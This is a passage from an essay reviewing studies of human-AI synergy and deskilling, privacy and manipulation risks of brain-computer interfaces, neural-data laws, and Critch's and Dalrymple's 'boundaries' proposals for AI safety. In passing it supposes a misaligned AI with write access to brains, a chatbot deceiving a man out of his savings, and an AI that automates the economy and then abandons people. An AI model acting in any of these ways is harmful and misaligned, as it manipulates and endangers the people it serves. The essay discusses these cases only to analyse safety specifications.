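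Practice could matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Synergy was somewhat higher in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out, although the evidence was tentative. Lack of practice is the best available reply for a defender of cyborgism, since Janus used GPT-3 intensively for about six months, far longer than most participants used the AI. Testing this reply would require a trial with similarly experienced users.

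### Skill after the AI is gone

These averages don't show how using AI affects the person. A 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, attracted wide attention because it measured how well doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

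That is a large decline for such experienced doctors in so little time, and lost skill may not fully explain it. The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never had the tool. The number of procedures also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below their earlier rate without it. Such tools usually raise detection, so this suggests that the workload or the patients had also changed.

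In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on mathematics practice with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose version gave hints designed by teachers scored 127% higher than the control group during practice and about the same on the exam. The trial covered one subject at one school, but random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot caused the differences.

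Adults who learn on the job show a similar effect. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with access to an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterward, compared with 67% for those without it, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster at the tasks either. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so they may have been keener to learn in the first place. Because the quiz was immediate, the study can't show whether the gap would last.

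These experiments show that people can fail to acquire a skill when an AI does the practice for them. "Deskilling" also implies that experts lose skills they already have, but there is less evidence for that, and it depends heavily on the colonoscopy study.

### Essays and brain activity

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 54 people from Boston-area universities to write short essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

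The researchers also estimated how strongly activity in different brain areas was linked. The links were strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT, with a difference of up to 55% on one measure. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. The nine who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided showed weaker links than people used to writing unaided, and seven of them failed the quotation test, compared with one of the nine who switched to ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues called the lasting effect "cognitive debt".

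The memory result is large and easy to believe, since people remember little of a text they didn't write. The evidence for a lasting debt is much weaker. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone of the University of South Australia pointed out that the unaided group had practiced writing without help three times by the end, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Familiarity with the task could explain the difference in brain activity, and a fair test would have given the former ChatGPT users three unaided sessions too. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues also criticized the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and its inconsistent reporting of the results.

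Even a reliable drop in brain connectivity would be hard to interpret. Someone who takes a bus uses their leg muscles less than someone who walks, but this shows only that the bus saves them some effort. To show harm, researchers would have to find that the person is later worse at walking.

### Telling amplification from delegation

Taken together, these studies suggest that an evaluation needs four scores: the person alone, the AI alone, the pair, and the person alone again later. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, turn them into formulas. They write Q_H for the human's score, Q_A for the AI's and Q_HA for the pair's. The amplification index is the pair's gain over the better of the two:

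CAI* = (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A)

The dependency ratio compares the AI's score with the pair's:

D = Q_A / Q_HA

The drift rate is the change in the person's unaided score between times t₁ and t₂:

HCDR = (Q_H(t₂) − Q_H(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

Amplification requires a positive CAI* and a drift rate of zero or more. If the drift rate is negative, the person is delegating and losing ability, even if the pair's results look good.

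Di Santi and Florida give the example of an operator who diagnoses faults from sensor readings. Alone, she is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, but together they are right 92% of the time. CAI* is (0.92 − 0.80)/0.80 = 0.15, so the pair is 15% more accurate than the AI alone. D is 0.80/0.92 = 0.87, which they class as dominated by the AI.

The example doesn't include a later test. Suppose that six months later the operator takes a test with the AI switched off, and that similar operators who never had the AI have improved from 0.70 to 0.74 in that time through ordinary experience. The table shows three possible results.

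| Operator's later score alone | Drift per month | Compared with operators who had no AI | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | −0.010 | −0.10 | She has lost skill |
| 0.71 | +0.002 | −0.03 | She has learned less than she would have |
| 0.76 | +0.010 | +0.02 | She has learned more |

The formula counts the middle case as amplification because her score did not fall. But, much like the Turkish students, she has missed most of the learning her colleagues got from doing the work. The drift rate therefore needs a comparison group, at least for anyone still improving.

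More fundamentally, the dependency ratio doesn't measure who did the work. If an expert who is right 92% of the time ignores the AI completely, the pair scores 0.92 and the AI alone scores 0.80. D is again 0.87, so the formula classes the expert as dominated by the AI, even though it had no effect on her answers.

To find out who did the work, an evaluator has to look at the process. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, distinguishes carrying out a step from governing it, which includes setting the goal, choosing the criteria, and deciding when to stop and what to conclude. A researcher can still govern a project in which an AI does all the searching and calculating. But a researcher who accepts the AI's framing of the problem and its standard for a good answer has given up part of that role, even if they type every word themselves. An evaluator could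 record these decisions separately, though Ru offers the distinction as a framework to test and has no measurements yet.

Di Santi and Florida tested their formulas only in a simulation of 1,000 people who relied on an AI always, half the time or never. No group achieved a positive CAI* until the researchers added a term that let human skill raise the pair's output, so the positive result depended on that assumption. The drift rate was −0.0004 for those who always used the AI and 0.0001 for those who never did, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. This is probably because the simulation averaged its results over a final period, by which time the constant users had little skill left to lose. An employer who started testing staff years after introducing an AI could likewise measure no drift because the staff had already lost the skill.

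The scores also go out of date when the AI changes. If an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 95% and the pair stayed at 92%, CAI* would fall from 0.15 to −0.03, and the operator, who used to improve the results, would now make them slightly worse. She might still be worth keeping for when the AI is down or meets a fault that is new to it, but only if her own score has not dropped.

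## Privacy, manipulation and control over the link

When an update changes how well a person works with an AI, the company that issued it has some power over that person. A neural interface can give the company more power, depending on what the device can do. A device that reads brain activity exposes neural data, and one that stimulates the brain can influence mood, perception or choice. Control of the software and servers lets the maker, or an intruder, decide how the device uses these abilities.

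### What neural recordings expose

Companies already collect neural data from healthy people, mostly with headsets that record from the scalp. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sell such devices and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Employers may want the data too. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes devices that, paired with algorithms, predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break.

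A headset can also pick up things its wearer did not mean to share. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic and colleagues (2012) showed 28 people images such as bank cards and digits while a cheap headset recorded their brain responses. These responses tend to be stronger for familiar or relevant images. The recordings reduced uncertainty about private facts, such as someone's bank or the first digit of a PIN, by about 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. For a single digit, that is like narrowing ten possibilities to between four and seven, which reveals some information but leaves too many possibilities to steal a PIN reliably.

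*Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that used MRI scans to reproduce the gist of new stories that people heard or silently told themselves. Three participants each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner to train it. A decoder trained on one person's brain did little better than chance on another's, and participants could defeat it by thinking about something else, such as a list of animals. Implants record in finer detail and can pick up some inner speech, but their decoders also need training with the user. For now, decoding a person's thoughts requires that person's cooperation, at least at first.

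A company can keep a recording, however, and analyze it again when the software improves. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a device records a neural signal, a program classifies the wearer as distracted, and another system rates the wearer as unsuitable for a job. Someone who agreed to the recording may not have known that it could be used to judge their suitability for a job. A company could build all of this today. The results might often be wrong, but a person can lose a job because of a wrong result too. Reading a person's political loyalties or secret plans without their help is still speculative.

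### What stimulation does to mood and choice

Doctors have found by accident that stimulating the wrong spot in the brain can change a person's mood within seconds. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani et al., 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. When her doctors turned on one contact of her electrode, she started to cry and spoke of guilt and hopelessness. These feelings disappeared less than 90 seconds after they turned it off.

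Stimulation can also affect judgment. People normally take longer to choose when two options look about equally good. *Hold Your Horses* (Frank et al., 2007) found that patients with Parkinson's disease did not slow down this way while their stimulators were on.

In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man whose stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With the stimulator off, he was bedridden but could think clearly about his situation. His doctors therefore had to turn it off to get a considered decision from him about whether to continue the treatment. He decided that he would rather have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

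Voon and colleagues (2008) collected results for 5,311 patients who had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease. Of these, 24 (0.45%) died by suicide and 48 (0.90%) attempted it. The suicide rate in the first year after the operation was well above that of the general population. The stimulation may not have caused the deaths, because the patients were seriously ill and doctors usually reduce their medication after the operation, which can itself lead to depression.

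Reducing medication can also help. Lhommée and colleagues (2018) analyzed a trial that randomly assigned 251 patients to stimulation plus medication or to medication alone. Over two years, impulsive and compulsive behavior decreased in the stimulation group and increased in the medication-only group, probably because patients with stimulators needed less of the dopamine medication that can cause compulsive gambling.

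Producing a particular mood on purpose is harder. Scangos and colleagues (2021) treated a woman with severe depression by briefly stimulating her brain when a device detected a pattern of activity linked to her symptoms. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days, and she later went into remission. But she was only one patient, and the team had tested her responses for days to choose where to put the electrodes. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) placed electrodes at the same target in all 90 people in their trial. After six months, 20% of those who received stimulation had improved substantially, compared with 17% of those whose devices were off.

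Someone who took control of a patient's brain stimulator could plausibly cause distress, impulsive behavior or a return of symptoms. There is no clinical evidence that they could install a particular belief or loyalty. A misaligned AI with write access would have the same problem unless it first discovered how the brain stores beliefs.

### Break-ins, updates and bankruptcies

Security researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes gain access to implanted devices. *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin et al., 2008) describes a laboratory attack that used radio equipment to read private data from a commercial heart device and change its treatment settings. *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (Marin et al., 2018) reports serious weaknesses in the wireless link of a commercial brain stimulator. In 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers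 in the United States, though it knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

A brain implant that connects to a phone and to online AI services has more points of entry than those older devices. Locking it down completely would also be dangerous, because a doctor may need to change its settings in an emergency when the patient is unconscious.

A BCI's maker already has access to the device, and could use an ordinary update to make the decoder's language model favor certain phrases or make an agent suggest a sponsor's products. There are no public reports of a BCI company doing this, but it would require no new neuroscience and no write access to the brain. Jakesch and colleagues shifted people's opinions with a biased writing assistant, and their participants could reject its suggestions far more easily than someone with a neural cursor can.

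The best-documented harm from manufacturers' control over neural devices is that companies stop supporting them. Second Sight, which made retinal implants, laid off most of its staff in 2020 when it was nearly bankrupt. For *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, Strickland and Harris (2022) interviewed users who learned of the company's troubles only when they needed help. One man in the Netherlands broke the external processor that his implant depended on and had to find a replacement without the company.

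Drew (2022), in *Abandoned*, described a similar case. Autonomic Technologies made an implant that treated cluster headaches, an extremely painful condition, by stimulating nerves behind the face. The company collapsed in 2019, after more than 700 people had received the device. Markus Möllmann-Bohle, a patient who had trained as an electrical engineer, kept his device working by repairing it himself, which most patients could not do.

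Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to set aside money for long-term support and to deposit their designs and software with a third party. For implants like Harrell's, the deposit would have to include the decoder and its language models, since the electrodes are useless without them.

### The argument that implants could make dictatorship permanent

A government could misuse neural interfaces on a much larger scale than a company or a hacker. In a 2020 forum post, "A New X-Risk Factor", and then in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, Rafferty (2021) argued that BCIs could make totalitarian rule stable enough to last indefinitely. The argument has five steps:

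1. Medical and commercial demand will produce cheap, powerful BCIs that much of the population uses.
2. Some authoritarian government will take control of its citizens' devices, or force people to have them.
3. Read access will let it detect dissent that people now keep to themselves, and write access will let it punish or suppress the thought.
4. Such a government could not fall to a revolt or a coup, and nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion.
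5. Free countries will still sometimes become dictatorships, but dictatorships will no longer become free, so over time more and more countries will be trapped.

The 2020 version put conservative probabilities on the stages, for the next 100 years. It gave a 70% chance that people would develop and widely adopt BCIs of the dangerous kind, a 30% chance that some country would then use them to control its population, and a 5% chance that this would spread worldwide. It gave a 90% chance that the system would reach everyone and a 90% chance that it would last. Multiplying these gives

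0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0085

or a little under 1%. With less cautious figures, the result was 5.4%.

The first premise is the weakest. Part of the support for the 70% figure was a 2011 survey in which 86% of BCI researchers expected devices for healthy users to be on the market within ten years. They were right if headsets count, but a headset can't detect whether someone is loyal, let alone change their loyalty. The argument depends on a device that can detect and change complex attitudes in people who are trying to resist it, and that is cheap enough to use on a whole population.

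The evidence so far suggests the opposite. Tang and colleagues' decoder needed hours of training with each person and failed when the person didn't cooperate. Holtzheimer and colleagues couldn't reliably relieve depression in volunteers who wanted to feel better. Each brain also develops its own way of representing complex ideas, so a system that worked on a few test subjects might not work on everyone else. If the chance of such a device this century were 7% rather than 70%, the total would fall to less than 0.1%.

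The fifth step also assumes that only dictators would benefit. If BCIs could reliably read intentions, they could make free societies more stable too. Soldiers could prove that they would refuse an order to overthrow the constitution, and national leaders could prove that they had no secret weapons program. This is as speculative as the original argument and depends on the same technology.

A more modest version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Police could intimidate people with a device that barely works, as long as those people believed it worked or suffered the consequences of its errors. This would make life under a dictatorship worse without making the dictatorship permanent, and existing headsets would be enough to do it.

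### Steering neurotechnology

Some advocates want to influence which neurotechnologies arrive first. They apply the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. Funders could favor devices that only read brain activity, need no surgery and process data locally. If headsets satisfied healthy consumers, demand for implants outside medicine would be lower.

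This plan would reduce the risks from write access, but it could increase surveillance, because an employer can easily hand out headsets but can't surgically implant devices in its staff. A read-only device would be safer only if its wearer controlled the recordings.

The main objection to restrictions is that they would delay treatment for disabled people. People with ALS typically live two to five years after their first symptoms, so if a rule delayed speech implants by two years, the implants would come too late for many of them. A ban on devices that both read and write would also rule out some epilepsy implants that patients already rely on. These are strong reasons not to restrict medical research by type of device. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a ban on selling patients' recordings or a duty to fund long-term support, which would add costs but need not delay a trial by years.

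### What the law protects

Most neural-data laws focus on recordings of neural activity, but a law can also cover mental states that AI infers from other data, such as a person's voice, heart rate or browsing history. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because so much about the mind can be learned without it.

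The broadest text is a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data that someone could use to infer mental states. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it also addresses manipulation, nudging and marketing to people while they sleep. It is not legally binding, so an employee could not sue under it if their employer ignored it.

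Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and objected that the company kept his recordings on its servers. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that using it for research required his express consent, even if it was anonymized. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, describes the ruling as the first to order the deletion of illegally collected brain data. The case concerned recordings, and the amendment does not mention conclusions about the mind that software draws from other sources.

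At least five US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, and each covers something different. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) explains why the term is hard to define. Typing on a keyboard involves the nervous system, so a broad definition could cover almost everything a person does with a computer, while a narrow one can leave out the information lawmakers wanted to protect. California's definition includes both the brain and the peripheral nerves, but excludes anything a business infers from non-neural information. Montana excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. A company could therefore estimate someone's emotions from their pupils without collecting "neural data" as either state defines it.

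The scope of these laws also depends on who holds the data and why. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a business uses or intends to use it to identify someone, which companies rarely do. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes Montana's framework as the most extensive, with detailed consent requirements for collection, marketing and research. But Victory points out that lawmakers added it to a genetic privacy law and kept that law's definition of a covered company, so it may not apply to a headset maker that handles no genetic data. Connecticut's law applies even to companies too small for the rest of the state's privacy act, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind*. The law also requires them to disclose whether they will use personal data to train large language models.

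Vermont's governor signed the newest of these laws on June 16, 2026, and it takes effect in 2028. National Law Review's *Vermont, The Green Mountain State, Gives Green Light to Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026) reports that businesses will need consent to process neural data and that consumers will be able to ask what a business has inferred from their personal data. However, Mondaq's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* notes that the law exempts data about employees and job applicants that employers process for employment purposes. The law would therefore not help the worker whom a system judged to be distracted. California lawmakers were considering rules specifically for workplace brain data in August 2026, according to CalMatters.

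Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act also bans some harmful manipulation by AI, and its preamble names brain-machine interfaces as one possible means of such manipulation.

| Law or text | Neural recordings | Mental states that AI infers from other data |
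|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Covered, but only as advice | Covered, but only as advice |
| Chile's constitution | Covered | Not mentioned |
| California | Covered, with stricter rules when a business uses them to infer characteristics | Excluded from neural data |
| Montana | Covered, but perhaps only for companies that handle genetic data | Excluded if the source is a physical effect such as breathing rate |
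| Connecticut | Covered if they come from the brain or spinal cord | Not excluded by name, but hard to fit into the definition |
| Colorado | Covered if used for identification | Some bodily data, if used for identification |
| Vermont, from 2028 | Covered, except in employment | Consumers can ask what a business has inferred |
| EU AI Act | Depends on the use | Emotion inference from biometric data banned at work and in schools |

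Conclusions that software draws from a neural recording probably count as neural data in most of these states, because the legal definitions cover information that comes from measuring the nervous system. Courts have not yet settled how far those definitions extend. For example, if an AI combines a headset recording with a user's messages and concludes that the user is depressed, a company could argue that the conclusion came mostly from the messages.

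The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that it must do so case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's responsibility. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study how to govern neural data and related data, such as eye movements, that can reveal mental states. The act would not itself give people new rights over these data.

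House Republicans proposed a national privacy standard, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would give people rights to see and delete their personal data, but *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would override state privacy laws and would not let individuals sue. Neural data could lose protection in some states unless the federal standard covered it as well as their laws do.

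Britain could add protection more quickly, because a 2025 law lets the government add new types of data to the "special category" that gets extra protection. Brain data does not automatically belong to that category, which surprised a jury of 20 members of the public consulted by the country's data regulator in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*. The jurors wanted a separate legal category for neural data and doubted that people give informed consent by accepting standard terms and conditions.

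A separate legal category for brain recordings would make them harder to misuse, but a company could still reach the same conclusion from other data. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues for laws based on how data is used, partly so that rules aimed at companies do not hold back basic brain research. Such a law could forbid an employer from rejecting someone because software rated them inattentive, whether the software had analyzed brain waves or typing speed. It would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can find out much more easily that a company sells headsets than what its software inferred about a job applicant. A right to ask what a business has inferred, like the one Vermont is introducing, would help if it also applied at work.

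## Defining a boundary between a person and an AI system

Most neural-data laws restrict what companies may do with certain kinds of information. Andrew Critch has proposed a more general protection, based on a mathematical definition of where a living thing ends and its surroundings begin. His proposal includes a way to measure, in bits, the influence that gets in or out by an irregular route. If this worked for people, engineers could test an implant or an AI agent against it without first agreeing on what people value.

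### Interior, actions, perceptions and environment

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V is the interior, which Critch calls the viscera. A person's thoughts and memories belong here.
- A is the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls. It includes speech and movement and corresponds to the person's actions.
- P is the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls. It includes the state of the eyes and ears and corresponds to perceptions.
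- E is the environment, meaning everything else.

Together, the four parts include everything, and they don't have to be separate regions of space. With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the interior only through perceptions, and the interior affects the environment only through actions. Real boundaries leak. For example, a virus can enter a person's body without being perceived, and a headset can record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

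Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that someone would learn about X from seeing Y if they already knew Z. For example, seeing a wet street helps a person guess whether people outside are carrying umbrellas, but it hardly helps if they already know that it is raining. Writing a prime for the next moment, Critch defines

infiltration = aggregate over time of I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

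exfiltration = aggregate over time of I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

An observer who knows everything about a woman's interior, actions and perceptions tries to predict her interior and actions a moment later. Infiltration is how much the prediction would improve, in bits, if the observer could also see the environment. Exfiltration, also in bits, is how much knowing her interior would help an observer who already sees everything else to predict her perceptions and environment a moment later. An implant with write access can cause infiltration, and one with read access can cause exfiltration.

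Critch leaves open how to aggregate over time, and suggests an average or a maximum. The choice matters for rare events. If time advances in one-second steps and an implant writes a single bit once a day, the maximum is 1 bit but the average is about 0.00001 bits. A safety test would need something close to the maximum, because one well-timed bit can do a lot of harm.

### An implant that writes one bit

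Suppose a server picks 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and an implant makes a group of neurons fire in the next moment if the bit is 1. The neurons are part of V, and nothing in V, A or P predicts the bit. An observer who can't see the server has one bit of uncertainty about the neurons, and seeing the server removes all of it, so the infiltration is 1 bit.

If the implant flips the bit by mistake with probability q, the infiltration is

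1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

At q = 0.11 this comes to 0.5 bits. An 11% error rate removes half the information because the observer can't tell which bits are wrong.

| What happens at each moment | Infiltration |
|---|---|
| The implant copies the server's random bit into V | 1 bit |
| It flips the bit 11% of the time | 0.5 bits |
| It flips the bit half the time | 0 |
| The server sends a 1 every time | 0 |
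| The modeler counts the implant as part of P | 0 |
| An AI persuades the user through a screen | 0 |

An implant that flips half the bits at random still drives the neurons, but it scores zero because observing the server's output no longer helps predict them. A server that always sends a 1 also scores zero, because the observer has no uncertainty to remove. The stimulation that caused despair in a Parkinson's patient within seconds would add at most one bit when her doctors switched it on, and nothing while they left it on.

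The hardware in the fifth row is unchanged, but the modeler now classifies the implant as a sense organ, like an eye. The server's bit sets the state of P, which sets the state of the neurons. An observer who knows P already knows the bit, so seeing the server adds no information and the infiltration falls to zero.

Persuasion follows the same path. When a chatbot deceives a man into giving up his savings, it changes the light from his screen, which changes the state of his eyes, which changes his brain. The infiltration is zero however dishonest the chatbot is. It would also be zero for the biased writing assistant that shifted people's opinions about social media.

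The measure detects influence that bypasses whatever the modeler has listed as perception. It does not measure how much the influence changes someone or whether they would object, and a company could get a perfect score for its implant by listing the implant's signals as perception. Sometimes that classification is right, since people with cochlear implants have good reason to treat them as ears. One defensible rule would count a device as perception only if its user can notice the signal, doubt it and shut it out, as people can with something they see. That rule would admit the cochlear implant and exclude the contact that caused despair, but it is a judgment about what people need and cannot be derived from the mutual information.

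The same difficulty arises without implants. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that the choice between them can change important quantities, such as the agent's best strategy. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world depending on what the person is doing with it. The boundary can also move with practice. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control. For example, a new BCI user may at first watch a cursor drift and, months later, move it as they once moved a hand.

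Even the length of a time step affects the score. Light that reaches the eye changes activity in the visual cortex in about a tenth of a second. If each step lasts a second, light can affect both the eyes and the interior within one step. The state of the eyes at the start of the step is then not enough to predict the state of the interior at the end, so ordinary seeing counts as infiltration. David Dalrymple, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, calls the single global clock in Critch's definition "clearly inadequate". He would prefer to record only which events can cause which others.

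### Crossing a boundary without violating it

Critch holds that some boundary crossings are not attacks. He gives the example of two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, opening up to each other to exchange DNA.

Critch explains why this is harmless using a decision rule, a function that takes an organism's current V, A and P and gives probabilities for its next V and A. The rule leaves out the environment, so it can describe the organism perfectly only when infiltration is zero. In his account, a living system is one whose decisions keep its own decision rule approximately true. If Bailey's rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary but doesn't violate it. Alex would violate it by piercing Bailey's membrane or disabling the process by which Bailey decides.

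By this test, a surgeon who puts electrodes into a patient's brain does not violate the patient's boundary if the patient's own decision process, working normally, led her to agree. Critch cites the Belmont Report, the US ethical guidelines for research on human subjects, as a precedent because it requires scientists to respect participants' autonomy.

The test is harder to apply after the operation. Suppose stimulation raises the chance that a woman approves of further stimulation from 50% to 95%. Her approval is weak evidence of what she would have decided without the stimulation. The man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator made him manic faced this problem, and his doctors switched the stimulator off before asking whether he wanted to keep it. An implant that writes to the brain therefore needs a way to return the decision, at least for a while, to the person who first agreed to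 it. The original consent also doesn't automatically cover a later software update that changes what the device writes.

A strict version of this requirement would go too far. Someone who chooses stimulation for depression wants it to change how she thinks and decides, so her old decision rule will describe her less well afterward. Critch's definition accommodates changes that the rule itself produces, such as learning, but it has no measure of how much external change a person can authorize in advance.

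*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a later post in which Critch applies the idea to people deciding whether to correct an AI. The AI must not weaken their ability to make that decision by "messing with" their perceptions, actions or thoughts. Since this list includes perceptions, Critch evidently does not think that zero infiltration is enough for safety.

### Boundaries as a minimal safety specification

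Dalrymple wants to use boundaries to state what a powerful AI must never do. According to *Safety first*, he reasons that safety requires only preventing actively harmful outcomes.

He calls the assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, "deontic" meaning concerned with duties and prohibitions. According to *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a post that Dalrymple endorsed, the hypothesis has three parts: people can identify a set of understandable features of possible futures, each with a score of zero or below; humanity very probably survives if all the scores stay near zero; and keeping them there is feasible with technology that science can reach. Dalrymple thinks respect for boundaries may be such a feature. Requiring it would demand less than the full set of values humanity would endorse on reflection, but enough to rule out killing everyone.

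In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he sketched a system that would use a specification of this kind. The AI would stay confined and produce plans for limited tasks over limited periods. People would accept only plans that provably met the safety criteria in a formal model of the world, including not violating anyone's boundaries. In March 2024 he added a note that the draft was largely out of date and that his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a British government research program, had replaced it.

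The specification deliberately leaves a lot out. It would cover violence and pandemics, which come from outside a person, but probably not cancer, which develops inside. An AI that cured people's cancer without asking would cross their boundaries.

Dalrymple has also described a "night-watchman", an AI that would guarantee everyone basic security and do nothing else. Its score would equal that of the worst-off citizen, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in access to natural resources. Taken literally, this means that if one person already stood at −5, the night-watchman could let a million others fall from 0 to −4 without changing its score. Adding up everyone's violations would fix that, but would also let the AI violate one person's boundary to protect several others. Chris Lakin, the compilation's author, considered minimizing net violations after a reader raised the case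 of killing Hitler in 1940, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

Surgery is a harder case for Dalrymple than for Critch, because an AI has to enforce the rule. He points out that an overzealous protector could stop a scalpel from cutting a cancer patient who wants the operation. He thinks the answer is what Critch calls boundary protocols, agreed procedures for opening a boundary, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics. This gap is serious for neural interfaces because every implant depends on consent. A protector without such protocols would either forbid all implants or rely on an informal test of consent that a clever AI could learn to satisfy.

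Even if consent were settled, people would still have to decide which boundaries to protect. A reader of the dialogue with Dalrymple raised three questions that measuring mutual information can't settle: when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, and how much alcohol someone can serve a guest before violating the guest's boundary.

Another objection is that an AI could harm people without crossing anyone's boundary. A reader of the compilation imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines, so that everyone dies. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft and therefore a violation. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an AI that had promised nothing, which could still let everyone starve.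 The night-watchman's guarantee of natural resources helps a little, though people in that position would need working farms and power stations more than access to land.

Users of implants already face a small version of the same problem. When Second Sight abandoned its retinal implants, it did not cross any user's boundary. A specification that covers dependence has to include duties to continue a service or hand it over, which come from contracts and law rather than a causal diagram.

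A commenter under Critch's post objected to the emphasis on boundaries. Boundaries help people cooperate so well, the commenter argued, that people come to value them for their own sake, like drivers who love their cars so much that they never get out. A baby begins with no boundary separate from its mother's and acquires one over years, a dying person gradually loses theirs, and two people locked in a closet must get along without much personal space. On this view, people should ask which boundaries suit their situation and goals instead of taking them as given.

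Critch can accept much of this. He suspects that living things come to respect boundaries because doing so helps them coordinate, though he calls this speculation. Organisms with very different preferences can still recognize a boundary from outside, because it shows in the flow of information. That would make boundaries a good default between humans and an alien kind of mind, even if friends and families rightly ignore many of them. But the commenter's examples also describe the lives of many BCI users. Someone with advanced ALS needs other people to wash, feed and move them, and may want an AI to finish their sentences. For that person, a good interface gives easy access to the right people or systems, and a score that rewards only separation would rate it badly.

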